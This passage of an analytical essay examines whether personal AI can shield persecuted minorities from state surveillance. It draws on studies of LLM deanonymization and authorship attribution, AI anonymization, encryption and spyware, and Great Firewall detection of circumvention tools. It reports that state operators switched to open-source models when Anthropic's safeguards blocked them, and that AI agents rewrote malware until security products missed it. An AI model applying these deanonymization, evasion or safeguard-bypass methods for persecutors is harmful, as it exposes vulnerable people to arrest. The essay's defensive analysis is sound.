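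Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, analyzed the same cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. Transnational repression is a state's surveillance, intimidation or punishment of people living outside its borders. According to a Chinese-language digest, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they see four changes. AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers this work used to require. It compiles exiles' scattered public traces, such as posts, membership pages and databases, into reports on their relationships, politics, whereabouts and weaknesses. It lets a few people supervise daily reporting. Its output can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

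The researchers add that Anthropic's report does not prove that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack, and that it covers only what one company could detect over a short period. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a fair sample of how states use AI. But Klein says that some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way, and no AI company can watch what they do there. The cases are good evidence that states are saving labor, but much weaker evidence about how many more people those states have caught.

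### Computing power

At the scale of these cases, the state's advantage lay in its records and its officers' power to act on a dossier, more than in computing power. The surveillance operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were not Anthropic's most capable, and one Iranian operator relied on free accounts. A dissident group could have used the same models for its own research.

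A large budget matters more when a government wants to examine everybody. Suppose an agency like Mali's has a language model read about 1,500 words of records every day for each of 25 million SIM cards. That is about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per card, or 50 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, this costs $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. Even a poor state can pay that for a national surveillance program, but few persecuted congregations could.

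But the congregation would have little use for that much computing power even if somebody donated it, since it has no records of 25 million people to read. The state's data and computing power reinforce each other, because having more data gives it more use for computing power, and cheap computing gives it a reason to collect data it would once have ignored.

A state can also use spare computing power to check its results. If a first search produces thousands of suspects, the state can have AI investigate each of them again before sending any officers. This is relevant to the main argument that AI surveillance will fail.

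### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers will get less from AI than they hope. When a system predicts who is dangerous, somebody must still choose how suspicious a person has to look before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass and anger many harmless people, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think that better AI can shift it but never remove it.

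Their main reason is that dissidents are rare. Suppose that ten people in a million are real threats and the system is 99% accurate. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. People also learn which words or movements attract attention, and start speaking in code or leaving their phones at home. Local officials corrupt the data by hiding or inventing trouble, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) adds that repression itself worsens the data, because frightened citizens stop revealing what they think and AI trained on their behavior learns less.

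Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and confined some to their homes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings. Nationwide demonstrations followed that November, and on December 7 the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

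This argument is strong when a government fears its whole population, but much weaker when it persecutes a minority, because a state that is after a group's members is looking for far more than ten people in a million. The table keeps accuracy at 99% and varies only the number of people the state wants to find.

| Targets per million people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are targets |
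|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (active dissidents) | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (a small sect) | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 (a 1% minority) | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 50,000 (a 5% minority) | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

For the 5% group, most of the people the system flags are members. The real share could be higher or lower, since the 99% figure is only an illustration and some groups are much easier to recognize than others. But a member of a sizable minority gets little of the protection that rarity gives a dissident in a large population. Rarity does help small hidden groups, since a secret sect with a thousand members per million people could still hide among ten times as many false alarms.

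According to the paper, "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". That holds for a single test, but a state can test people twice. If it checks the 10,000 harmless people against different evidence, and the second check is also 99% accurate, only about 100 of them remain under suspicion. Real checks would do worse, because someone who looks suspicious in one set of records often looks suspicious in another. Until recently, checking 10,000 people again would have taken a large staff, but an office that produces thousands of investigations a month could do it within the year.

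The government also faces less opposition when its mistakes fall on an unpopular group. The Health Code provoked a backlash because it could confine anybody, including members of the majority. If police wrongly mark a Uyghur shopkeeper as an extremist, most people who hear about it may not care, and some will think the police were being careful. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with ECPS, a center that studies populism, Anastasopoulos warns of a related problem he calls "automated majoritarianism", in which AI systems that rely on past data and averages process typical cases efficiently and put minorities at a disadvantage.

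Most of the surveillance in Anthropic's report also avoids the dilemma. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* concedes that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, and most of the people in the Chinese dossiers had already been identified as targets. The operator in Syria searched for unknown people, but a mistake there led to nothing worse than an unanswered message. The dilemma should be a bigger problem for Mali's agency if it starts arresting people because software inferred a secret meeting from their phones' movements, since phones are often near each other for innocent reasons.

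Bad data from officials is a weakness, and Iran's figure of 6,388 profiles might be an example. But false records can hurt a minority as much as accurate ones. An officer who has to find a quota of extremists will probably fill it with people nobody important will defend.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also use Iran to show the limits of cameras. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters, and may have killed more than 30,000 people, by their account. The cameras failed to stop a movement that included a large part of the country, but a minority of 5% can't fill the streets of every province. Judging by Iran, such a minority has little reason to expect safety even when surveillance fails.

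The argument is more hopeful for minorities when it concerns the fear of surveillance. People who believe that the state sees everything will censor themselves, so the state doesn't have to watch them. The paper calls this the "panopticon bluff" and argues that activists should publicize the system's errors. A congregation that knows what the police can track might keep meeting when it would otherwise have disbanded. But it would need accurate information, because underestimating a system like Lakana 360 could be worse than overestimating it.

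The state also has to act on what its surveillance finds. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian 2026) argues that autocrats still depend on people to carry out coercion, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. AI may reduce that dependence. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) summarizes an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that autocrats could use AI to monitor their subordinates more closely or to replace them. Rulers need such tools most when the police dislike their orders. In a popular persecution, many officers share the majority's opinion of the minority and will make the arrests without much supervision.

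## Hiding identity and group membership

Even willing police have to know whom to arrest. Members of a persecuted minority can hide their membership, as when a nurse who lives under her own name conceals that she belongs to a banned church. They can also hide their identity, as a blogger might by writing openly as a member of that church without giving his name.

The state uncovers hidden identities and hidden group membership in much the same way. It collects data, links data from different sources, infers the missing fact and passes the result to someone who can act on it. A personal AI can interfere with this process, but it can do far more about a post its user has not yet published than about a record the state already has.

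### Collecting data

An AI can read a draft post and warn that the tram in the photo reveals the city. People miss clues like this, especially when each one is weak. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) considers an investigator who combines all of a person's captions, photos, avatars and posting times, and checks them with image recognition and map searches. The user's own AI can run the same check before the investigator does.

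Intent-aligned AI can also watch for phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or installing spyware. Attackers use AI for phishing too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information. The agents then wrote phishing emails that people clicked on about as often as on emails written by human experts.

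An assistant that checks every link and sender address should catch many of these. It would have more trouble with a message that an officer sends from a friend's real account, using the friend's phone. Even the friend's writing style proves little now, because models can imitate it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only their usernames and the forum, and then asked the same model who had written the results. For 45% of the 166 users whom the model knew well and could recognize from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the real person.

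The assistant can also reveal what its user wants to hide. *InferPriv* (2026) tested replies that assistants write on a user's behalf, and found that recipients could often guess sensitive facts that weren't in the replies. For example, if an assistant declines every meeting at noon on Fridays because its user is Muslim, a colleague could infer the user's religion.

No personal AI can change what the state has already recorded. If the nurse's school file lists her religion, careful posting won't remove it. She can't easily hide her face either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) recounts how US immigration officers searched for undocumented immigrants by using facial recognition on driver's license photos, which people had posed for so they could drive legally.

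### Linking accounts to people

If the blogger uses a platform that obeys the state, the police can ask it who he is. Otherwise they have to identify him themselves. This used to take a skilled investigator hours, and few pseudonymous writers were worth that much time.

Lermen and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a security agency could try 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000.

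For larger searches, the researchers built an automated system. A language model extracts identifying details from each account's posts, such as jobs, interests and places. A search then finds the most similar profiles, and a stronger model reasons about which of them fits. The system makes a guess only if its confidence score is high enough. The researchers used it to compare 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set it so that 99% of its guesses were right, it found the matching account for 45.1% of the profiles. A method adapted from research that predates language models found 0.1%.

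The people in these tests had publicly linked their accounts, so they weren't trying very hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the share of people the system finds, but argue that it should not make wrong guesses look rarer than they are.

They also tested the system on Reddit users, and estimate that a version of it could find at least 9% of the matches, with 90% of its guesses correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would weaken Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument that rare dissidents can hide among false alarms. But to be that precise, the system must wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. The test included only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure an error that rare.

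### Inferring what a text doesn't state

The nurse has a different problem, because the police already know her name and want to know what group she belongs to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough test of whether language models could infer personal traits from ordinary writing. The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, including age, income, location and place of birth. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it worked 240 times as fast as human labelers at roughly a hundredth of the cost. In one example, an imagined commuter complains online about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred from that comment alone that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make hook turns.

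None of the eight traits was religion or ethnicity, so the study does not show how well models detect membership in a persecuted group. But writers may reveal their religion or ethnicity through the same kind of clues, such as using a particular word for "grandmother" or taking a day off when nobody else has a holiday.

By late 2026, models could often identify a writer from a single text. Desai and colleagues asked them who had written a text, without providing web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organizers had never made the reviews public, so the model can't have memorized who wrote them. The model also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. A username doesn't give the person's real name, but it leads to everything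 else they have posted under it.

The model's success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in its training data. It identified who wrote 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by inactive users. An exiled journalist or a well-known preacher is therefore probably easier to identify than a shopkeeper who rarely posts. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, researchers and Reddit users writing in English. Models may identify fewer people who write in a minority language, because their training data contains less of it.

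### Attack and defense on the same texts

Language models can also remove the clues they are good at finding. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess a writer's traits and another rewrite the text that revealed them, for up to five rounds. The rewritten comments revealed much less about their writers than comments processed by a commercial Microsoft tool, and people found them far more readable. The Microsoft tool mainly masks things like names and addresses, so it misses indirect clues to location, such as a mention of hook turns.

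The rewriting hid specific facts much better than general ones. After three rounds, the attacker identified the writer's city only 1.3% of the time but still got the country right 46.1% of the time. Membership in a large minority is more like a country than a city, since many small habits of language and topic point to it. Staab and colleagues also noticed that the attacker sometimes guessed correctly from stereotypes after the rewriting had removed the real evidence, as when it inferred that a writer was a woman because the subject was lipstick.

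Later studies tested rewriting against agents that can search the web for the person behind a text. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so each had a known correct answer. It tested several defenses on 143 of the interviews whose subject at least one attacker had identified. Masking names did little. Replacing true details with plausible false ones was the most effective change to the text, although some attackers detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors.

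*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) uses 53 real interviews whose speakers an AI agent had already identified. In the paper's system, a model with web search first finds the details that could identify the speaker. The system then replaces those details with vaguer ones and keeps the rest of the text.

The table gives the share of texts for which the attacker succeeded, which means guessing a trait in the 2024 study and naming the writer or speaker in the others. Ranges cover different attackers and versions of the defense.

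| Texts | No protection | Names masked | AI rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit profiles (Staab and colleagues, 2024) | 87% | 66% | 42% |
| Artificial interviews (Wen and Li) | 75% | 62% | 46%, or 34% with false details |
| Real interviews (Li and colleagues) | 100%, by selection | 49–75% | 0–13% |
| Reddit comments (Desai and colleagues) | 17% | not tested | 10% |

The interview results are encouraging, since a member of a minority who uses a good rewriting system is much safer than one who only deletes names. Li and colleagues got equally good protection from open-weight models, but they tested against older attackers than Desai and colleagues did, and they warn that this protection is hard to make future-proof.

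Averages also overstate how well the defense works, because a state can try several models on the same text. With false details added, the average attacker in Wen and Li's test correctly named 34% of the speakers, but for 69% of the speakers, at least one of the twelve attackers gave the right name. The state would still have to work out which answer was right.

Simple paraphrasing did worst against Desai and colleagues' attackers, partly because it leaves the subject matter intact. Systems built to change style do better against attackers that rely on style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) cut the accuracy score of such attackers by 60–70% on blogs and reviews. A blogger can change how he writes more easily than what he writes about, especially if his purpose is to report what is happening to his church.

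### Two hundred posts

These tests mostly ask whether an attacker succeeds once, but a blogger has to stay hidden every time he posts. Suppose that each post has the same chance, p, of giving him away, independently of the others. After n posts:

chance of still being anonymous = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each post has a 1% chance of exposing the person who wrote it, the chance of staying anonymous through 200 posts is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the risk per post is 0.1%, the chance of staying anonymous is about 82%. Someone who posts once a week would have an even chance of exposure after 69 weeks at the higher risk, and after about 13 years at the lower one.

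Protection that looks modest for one post can therefore matter a great deal over many posts, but it has to be very effective. If rewriting reduced the risk by the same proportion as in the test on Reddit comments, p would fall from 1% to about 0.6%, and the blogger's chance of staying unidentified after 200 posts would rise only to 29%. If it matched the worst result for Li and colleagues' best version, the chance would be 77%.

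Real posts are not independent, partly because risk differs greatly between people. Desai and colleagues ran the same Reddit comments through Claude Fable 5.2 five times. The model named the writer correctly in all five runs for 92.7% of comments by the users most familiar to it, but for only 0.4% of comments by users completely unfamiliar to it. The first post may be enough to identify a familiar writer, while an unfamiliar one may be safe from this particular attack for years.

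Clues also add up, which makes the formula too optimistic. A post that mentions a night shift and another that mentions a river may each be harmless but together point to one hospital. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites a test in which an attacker tried to place the true author of some Reddit comments on a shortlist of eight. The attacker succeeded 2% of the time with one comment and 93% with 16. If each comment had carried an independent 2% risk, the combined risk from 16 would have been only 28%. Lermen and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who discussed movies in different Reddit communities. Their system matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one movie in both communities and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

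A personal AI can allow for this if it sees the whole account. Ma and colleagues generate several versions of each post and choose the combination that makes the account as a whole hardest to link with the author's other posts. The reduction in risk grew with the number of posts. But an assistant that remembers every post, and the private facts behind it, holds a record that the police would want. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studies the danger that somebody obtains an assistant's stored memory and has a language model read it.

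### Old posts and new models

The blogger's AI can protect his next post with the best methods available that day, but it can't do the same for a post from 2019. Deleting the old post doesn't remove copies that other people may have made, or what a model has already learned from it.

Researchers noticed this problem earlier with photographs. Programs such as Fawkes, which people downloaded more than 500,000 times, make small changes to a picture so that facial-recognition systems trained on it will learn the wrong face. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that users alter a picture once, before posting it, but the altered picture must fool every future model, so whoever collects the pictures can wait for a better model.

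For text, the wait for a better model can be short. In Desai and colleagues' Reddit test, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, identified who wrote 17% of the comments. Claude Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified who wrote 31% of the same comments. More computing power helps as well. For users about whom Fable 5.2 had little information, its success rate rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. A state that stores everything can therefore return to its hardest cases whenever models improve or computing gets cheaper.

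Better models also help defenders. Staab and colleagues found in 2024 that stronger models were better at anonymizing text, and argued that this could offset the growing threat. That is plausible for new posts, but better models help only the attacker when the posts are already public.

People who start again under a new name can still be linked to their old accounts. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comment histories into two parts, with a year's gap between them, and had their system match the parts. It matched about a third of the users, and 99% of its matches were correct. Those users had not tried to change their habits, and someone who had an AI rewrite everything they posted after the gap would probably be harder to match.

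The law can change as well as the technology. Someone who posted pictures of a religious festival when the festival was legal had no reason to hide anything. If the government bans the religion five years later, those pictures become evidence against her, and her AI can only help her find and delete them.

### From a guess to an arrest

Once an agency has a name, it has to decide whether to act on it, and the models' confidence can help with that decision. In Wen and Li's study, 89–97% of the high-confidence answers from the six strongest attackers with web search were right. An agency could act on those answers and ignore the rest.

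Rewriting often leaves the attacker with a weaker guess instead of none, which protects people only from officials who want to be sure before they act. Some agencies will not be so careful. Hussain and Vincent cite reports that China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system used in Xinjiang, has led to interventions based on uncertain predictions. When Wen and Li's attackers had the right person in their search results but did not choose that person, they named someone else 81.6% of the time. A blogger who plants false details to protect himself may therefore lead the police to someone else.

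At this stage, a personal AI can no longer hide its user. It might help her notice that the police have been asking about her, or help her plan how to leave the country, but it can't change the officer's file.

Even successful hiding harms the group. The nurse may escape arrest all her life, but if she conceals her faith well enough to fool a state that reads everything, other believers will have trouble finding her too. She may also not dare to teach her faith to her children, who could repeat it at school. A community can survive in secret if its members already know and trust one another, as Japan's hidden Christians did. Hiding also puts little pressure on the government to stop the persecution, because a government that can no longer find any members may well conclude that its ban is working.

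## Encryption and censorship circumvention as precedents

Encryption is the strongest evidence that software can protect weak people from a powerful state. It makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key. Circumvention tools such as VPNs, which let people reach blocked websites and services, have a more mixed record. How much personal AI can do for a minority depends a good deal on which of the two it resembles.

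### The cost of guessing a key

A key is a random string of ones and zeros, or bits. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, comes in versions with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only try one key after another. A one-bit key has two possible values and a two-bit key has four, so each added bit doubles the search:

number of possible keys = 2ⁿ

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A state with a billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Its chance of finding the right key in the first year would be about one in 11 billion. If it spent ten times as much, the chance would rise to about one in a billion.

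A user's phone can encrypt or decrypt a message in a fraction of a second. If a state spent ten times as much on searching for the key, adding four bits to the key would cancel the increase. Moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key takes about 40% more computing and makes the attacker's search 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as long.

Encryption gives the defender an unusually large advantage, d, in the contest formula. A state has an even chance of finding the key once it has tried half of the possibilities, so one encryption by the user balances about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses by the state, and d equals that number. By comparison, the group with 1% of national income needed a d of about 129 for a 90% chance of success. Faster guessing barely matters at this scale. If AI made the state's guessing a million times as fast, a key 20 bits longer would undo the gain.

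Minorities also get encryption almost free, because banks, armies and ministries need the same ciphers and pay for the research. In 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, for more than a billion people. These users didn't have to learn anything or even know about the change. In many countries, nearly everyone now uses an encrypted app, so having one reveals little about the phone's owner.

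### Ways around the mathematics

A state that can't break the cipher can look at metadata, the data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and where. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." A messaging service has to know where to deliver each message. Even if it keeps no records, a phone company may notice that the same forty phones receive data whenever one of them sends some.

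When a state persecutes people for belonging to a group, metadata can be more dangerous to them than content. Police looking for members of a banned church don't need to read a woman's messages to the priest if they know she writes to him every Saturday. Tor, a free network run largely by volunteers, reduces this risk by passing traffic through three computers, so that whoever runs one of them can't see both who the user is and what site she is visiting. But someone who can watch the traffic at both ends may still be able to use its timing to link her to the site.

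Spyware gets around encryption by reading messages on the phone, where the owner has to be able to read them too. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which has infected some phones without the owner clicking on anything. In 2016, NSO reportedly charged governments $650,000 to hack ten phones, plus a $500,000 installation fee. At that rate, hacking 10,000 members of a banned church would cost about $650 million. Encryption would still help most of them a great deal even though it couldn't stop Pegasus, because the state would have to pay to hack each person instead of reading everyone's messages as they crossed the network.

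States don't always have to pay for each person they spy on. In 2019, Google researchers disclosed that a small group of hacked websites had been infecting visitors' iPhones. Apple said there were fewer than a dozen sites, with content related to the Uyghur community. Newer spyware is also in use alongside Pegasus. In January 2025, WhatsApp said that spyware from another Israeli company, Paragon, had targeted about 90 users, including journalists.

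AI may lower the price per person further. Anthropic describes an operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, whose tools could infect both Android phones and iPhones. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The operators also took over WhatsApp accounts by linking their own computer as an extra device, then copied conversations in bulk while suppressing the read receipts that might have alerted the owner. WhatsApp's encryption is designed to let linked devices read messages, so the operators did not have to break it.

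The main targets were Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, who would have been worth attacking even when attacks took more labor. But Anthropic argues that when attacks take less labor, "previously marginal targets" become worthwhile. In one month, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used a workflow to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment. Flaws in an up-to-date iPhone are much harder to find. If AI makes finding them cheap, police could afford to hack ordinary churchgoers, and encryption would lose much of the protection it provides by making surveillance expensive.

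Police can also seize the phone. A strong key protects its contents, but the owner usually unlocks that key with a much weaker passcode. A six-digit passcode has a million possible values, or about 20 bits. Apple designs iPhones so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so police with a tool that bypassed the limit on wrong guesses could try all million in about 22 hours. A passcode of six random lowercase letters and digits could take them up to five and a half years to guess, but it gives no protection if an officer can frighten the owner into typing it.

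Groups are more exposed than individuals. Suppose each of 40 people in a group chat has a 1% chance per year of the police seizing their phone while it is unlocked. The chance that the police seize at least one such phone in a year is 33%, and that phone would show them everybody's messages. Setting messages to delete themselves after a day would limit what the police find, but they would still see the list of members.

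### Apple's withdrawal in Britain

Governments can use the law to take encryption away from users without having to break it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the files even if a court orders it to. The British government served Apple with a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to hand over data. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. TechTarget reported that the change affected backups, stored files and photos. Apple says that 15 other categories of iCloud data remain end-to-end encrypted by default, and that it has never built a backdoor and never will.

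The government refused for almost two years to say whether the notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that it did. Martin reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that the judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and that a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027. The text of the notice remains secret. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

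A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". The British powers have safeguards, and nobody has accused the government of using this notice to persecute a minority. But a government that wanted a minority's photos and backups could issue the same kind of order. It would take some lawyers' time, and would work equally well whether the encryption key was 128 or 256 bits long. Backups are especially important because an ordinary iCloud backup can include the key to a person's stored messages.

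### Weaknesses found with AI

The search would take 11 billion years only if the attacker has no shortcut. Mathematicians haven't proved that none exists, so confidence in a cipher comes from many capable people trying to break it and failing. People have recently begun using AI in these attempts too.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened AES-128 that scrambles the data seven times instead of the usual ten. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to Human Progress, the attack on the weakened AES improved on earlier human research by a factor of 200 to 1,000. Nobody has reported a thousandfold shortcut against the full cipher, but even that would remove only about ten bits of security and leave the imaginary state searching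 for 11 million years.

Public-key cryptography is more worrying. It lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key even if others are eavesdropping, and it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem hard to solve. A method for solving one of these problems could remove most of the protection at once. Many systems rely on elliptic curves or on RSA, an older method. Post-quantum algorithms, designed to withstand future quantum computers, were already due to replace both.

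On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about flaws in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", which their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies write that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. They intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

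The statement omits which algorithms are affected and how much easier they are to break. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the flaws merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or crack them completely. Users therefore cannot tell from the statement whether a state can now read their old messages.

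Outside experts have made a good guess at the algorithms. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) notes that an NSA advisory from the same week told organizations to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, which he took to imply a break in elliptic-curve systems. An unnamed source later told him that P-256, a standard curve, was "broken", but he warns that cryptographers use this word for anything weaker than expected, even if nobody can exploit it in practice. In an analysis quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reached a similar conclusion about 256-bit curves in general and inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The curves he lists include Curve25519, which Signal and WhatsApp have both used to set up encrypted conversations.

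If Valsorda is right, people whose messages somebody has already recorded are at greatest risk. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. A government that stored a minority's traffic in 2021 may be able to read it once it learns of the attack or finds one itself, and no update can protect its stored copy. Recent messages should be safer on apps that have added post-quantum encryption, as Signal did in 2023 and iMessage in 2024.

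Better algorithms already exist to protect new messages. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises users to keep their software up to date so that they get these algorithms quickly. Apple, Google, Microsoft and others have joined the call for a faster change, so the congregation doesn't have to pay for it. However, members whose phones no longer receive updates won't get the new algorithms.

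The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography needs. Schneier is uneasy because the replacements are newer and fewer people have tried to break them. The December findings also qualify the argument from key length. A state gains almost nothing by spending more on guessing keys, but spending more on mathematical research with stronger models could pay off suddenly.

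### Disguise and detection in China

Circumventing censorship is harder than encrypting a message, because the tool also has to hide that anyone is using it. A basic VPN sends encrypted traffic to a server abroad, which fetches the blocked page and sends it back. The censor can't read the traffic, but it can block the server. The operators then have to set up new servers or disguise the traffic so that the censor doesn't notice the servers.

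China's censorship system, the Great Firewall, had begun testing suspicious servers by August 2011. In this technique, called active probing, the firewall connects to a suspected server, sends it specially prepared messages, and blocks it if it responds like a circumvention tool. In 2012, the firewall recognized Tor by an unusual list of encryption methods that Tor sent at the start of each connection, then probed the server to confirm that it was running Tor.

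In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues describe how this contest continued. Tools such as Shadowsocks encrypted every byte, including the opening greeting, so that the firewall would find no telltale pattern. From May 2019, the firewall used the length and randomness of the first packet to pick out likely Shadowsocks servers, and then probed them. Developers changed the servers so that probes would reveal nothing distinctive, and from September 2020 China was no longer blocking them. On November 6, 2021, users began to report that their servers had stopped working. This time the firewall had blocked them without probing them first.

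To find out how it was doing this, Wu and colleagues sent their own data between computers in China and the US. They first sent packets made of one byte (eight bits) repeated 100 times. Of the 256 possible bytes, 40 led to blocking, and all 40 had exactly four ones and four zeros. The other 30 bytes with four ones got through because they stood for printable characters such as letters. Encrypted data looks random, so about half its bits are ones, while ordinary traffic usually contains headers and padding that change this proportion.

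The firewall blocked traffic it couldn't identify as ordinary. It let a connection through if the first packet averaged no more than 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones per byte, if it contained enough printable characters, or if it began like normal web traffic. A tool could therefore avoid being blocked by making the first six bytes it sent printable. The researchers shared their findings with the developers of Shadowsocks, Psiphon, Lantern and other tools, who began adopting fixes in January 2022. The fixes helped millions of people and reportedly still worked in February 2023.

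The rule would also have blocked about 0.6% of normal connections at the American university where the team tested it. If one connection in a thousand came from a circumvention tool, the firewall would wrongly block about six ordinary connections for each one it caught. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same problem with rare targets. Perhaps to limit the damage, the firewall applied the rule to only about a quarter of connections, and only to certain data centers. Someone who regularly used a circumvention tool was still likely to be blocked. After ten connections to a server, they had about a 95% chance of having triggered the rule at least once, and each time it blocked them from that server for three minutes.

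According to Wu's slides on the research, this blocking ended on March 15, 2023, two days after the annual session of China's legislature. It had begun two days before an important party meeting. Another campaign, against tools that imitate ordinary encrypted web traffic, began in October 2022, shortly before a party congress. The timing doesn't prove that the meetings caused the blocking, but it suggests that tools may be blocked when politics is tense, which is when some people need them most.

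The main periods of success in these contests lasted a little over a year.

| Method | Worked for | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowsocks servers that resist probing | September 2020 to November 2021, about 14 months | The firewall learned to detect random-looking traffic |
| Fixes for that detection | January 2022 to at least February 2023, about 13 months | Nothing; China stopped this kind of blocking in March 2023 |
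| Signal's domain fronting | December 2016 to spring 2018, about 16 months | Google and Amazon stopped allowing it |

The first two rows also allow a rough estimate of what AI would change. Suppose a disguise works for 14 months and developers then need two months to replace it, so the tool works 88% of the time. If AI halves both periods, the tool still works 88% of the time but is interrupted twice as often. If AI helps only the censor, and each disguise lasts seven months, the figure falls to 78%. If AI helps only the developers, and each replacement takes one month, it rises to 93%. As in the contest formula, equal help changes little, and the outcome depends on which side gains more.

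### Automated evasion

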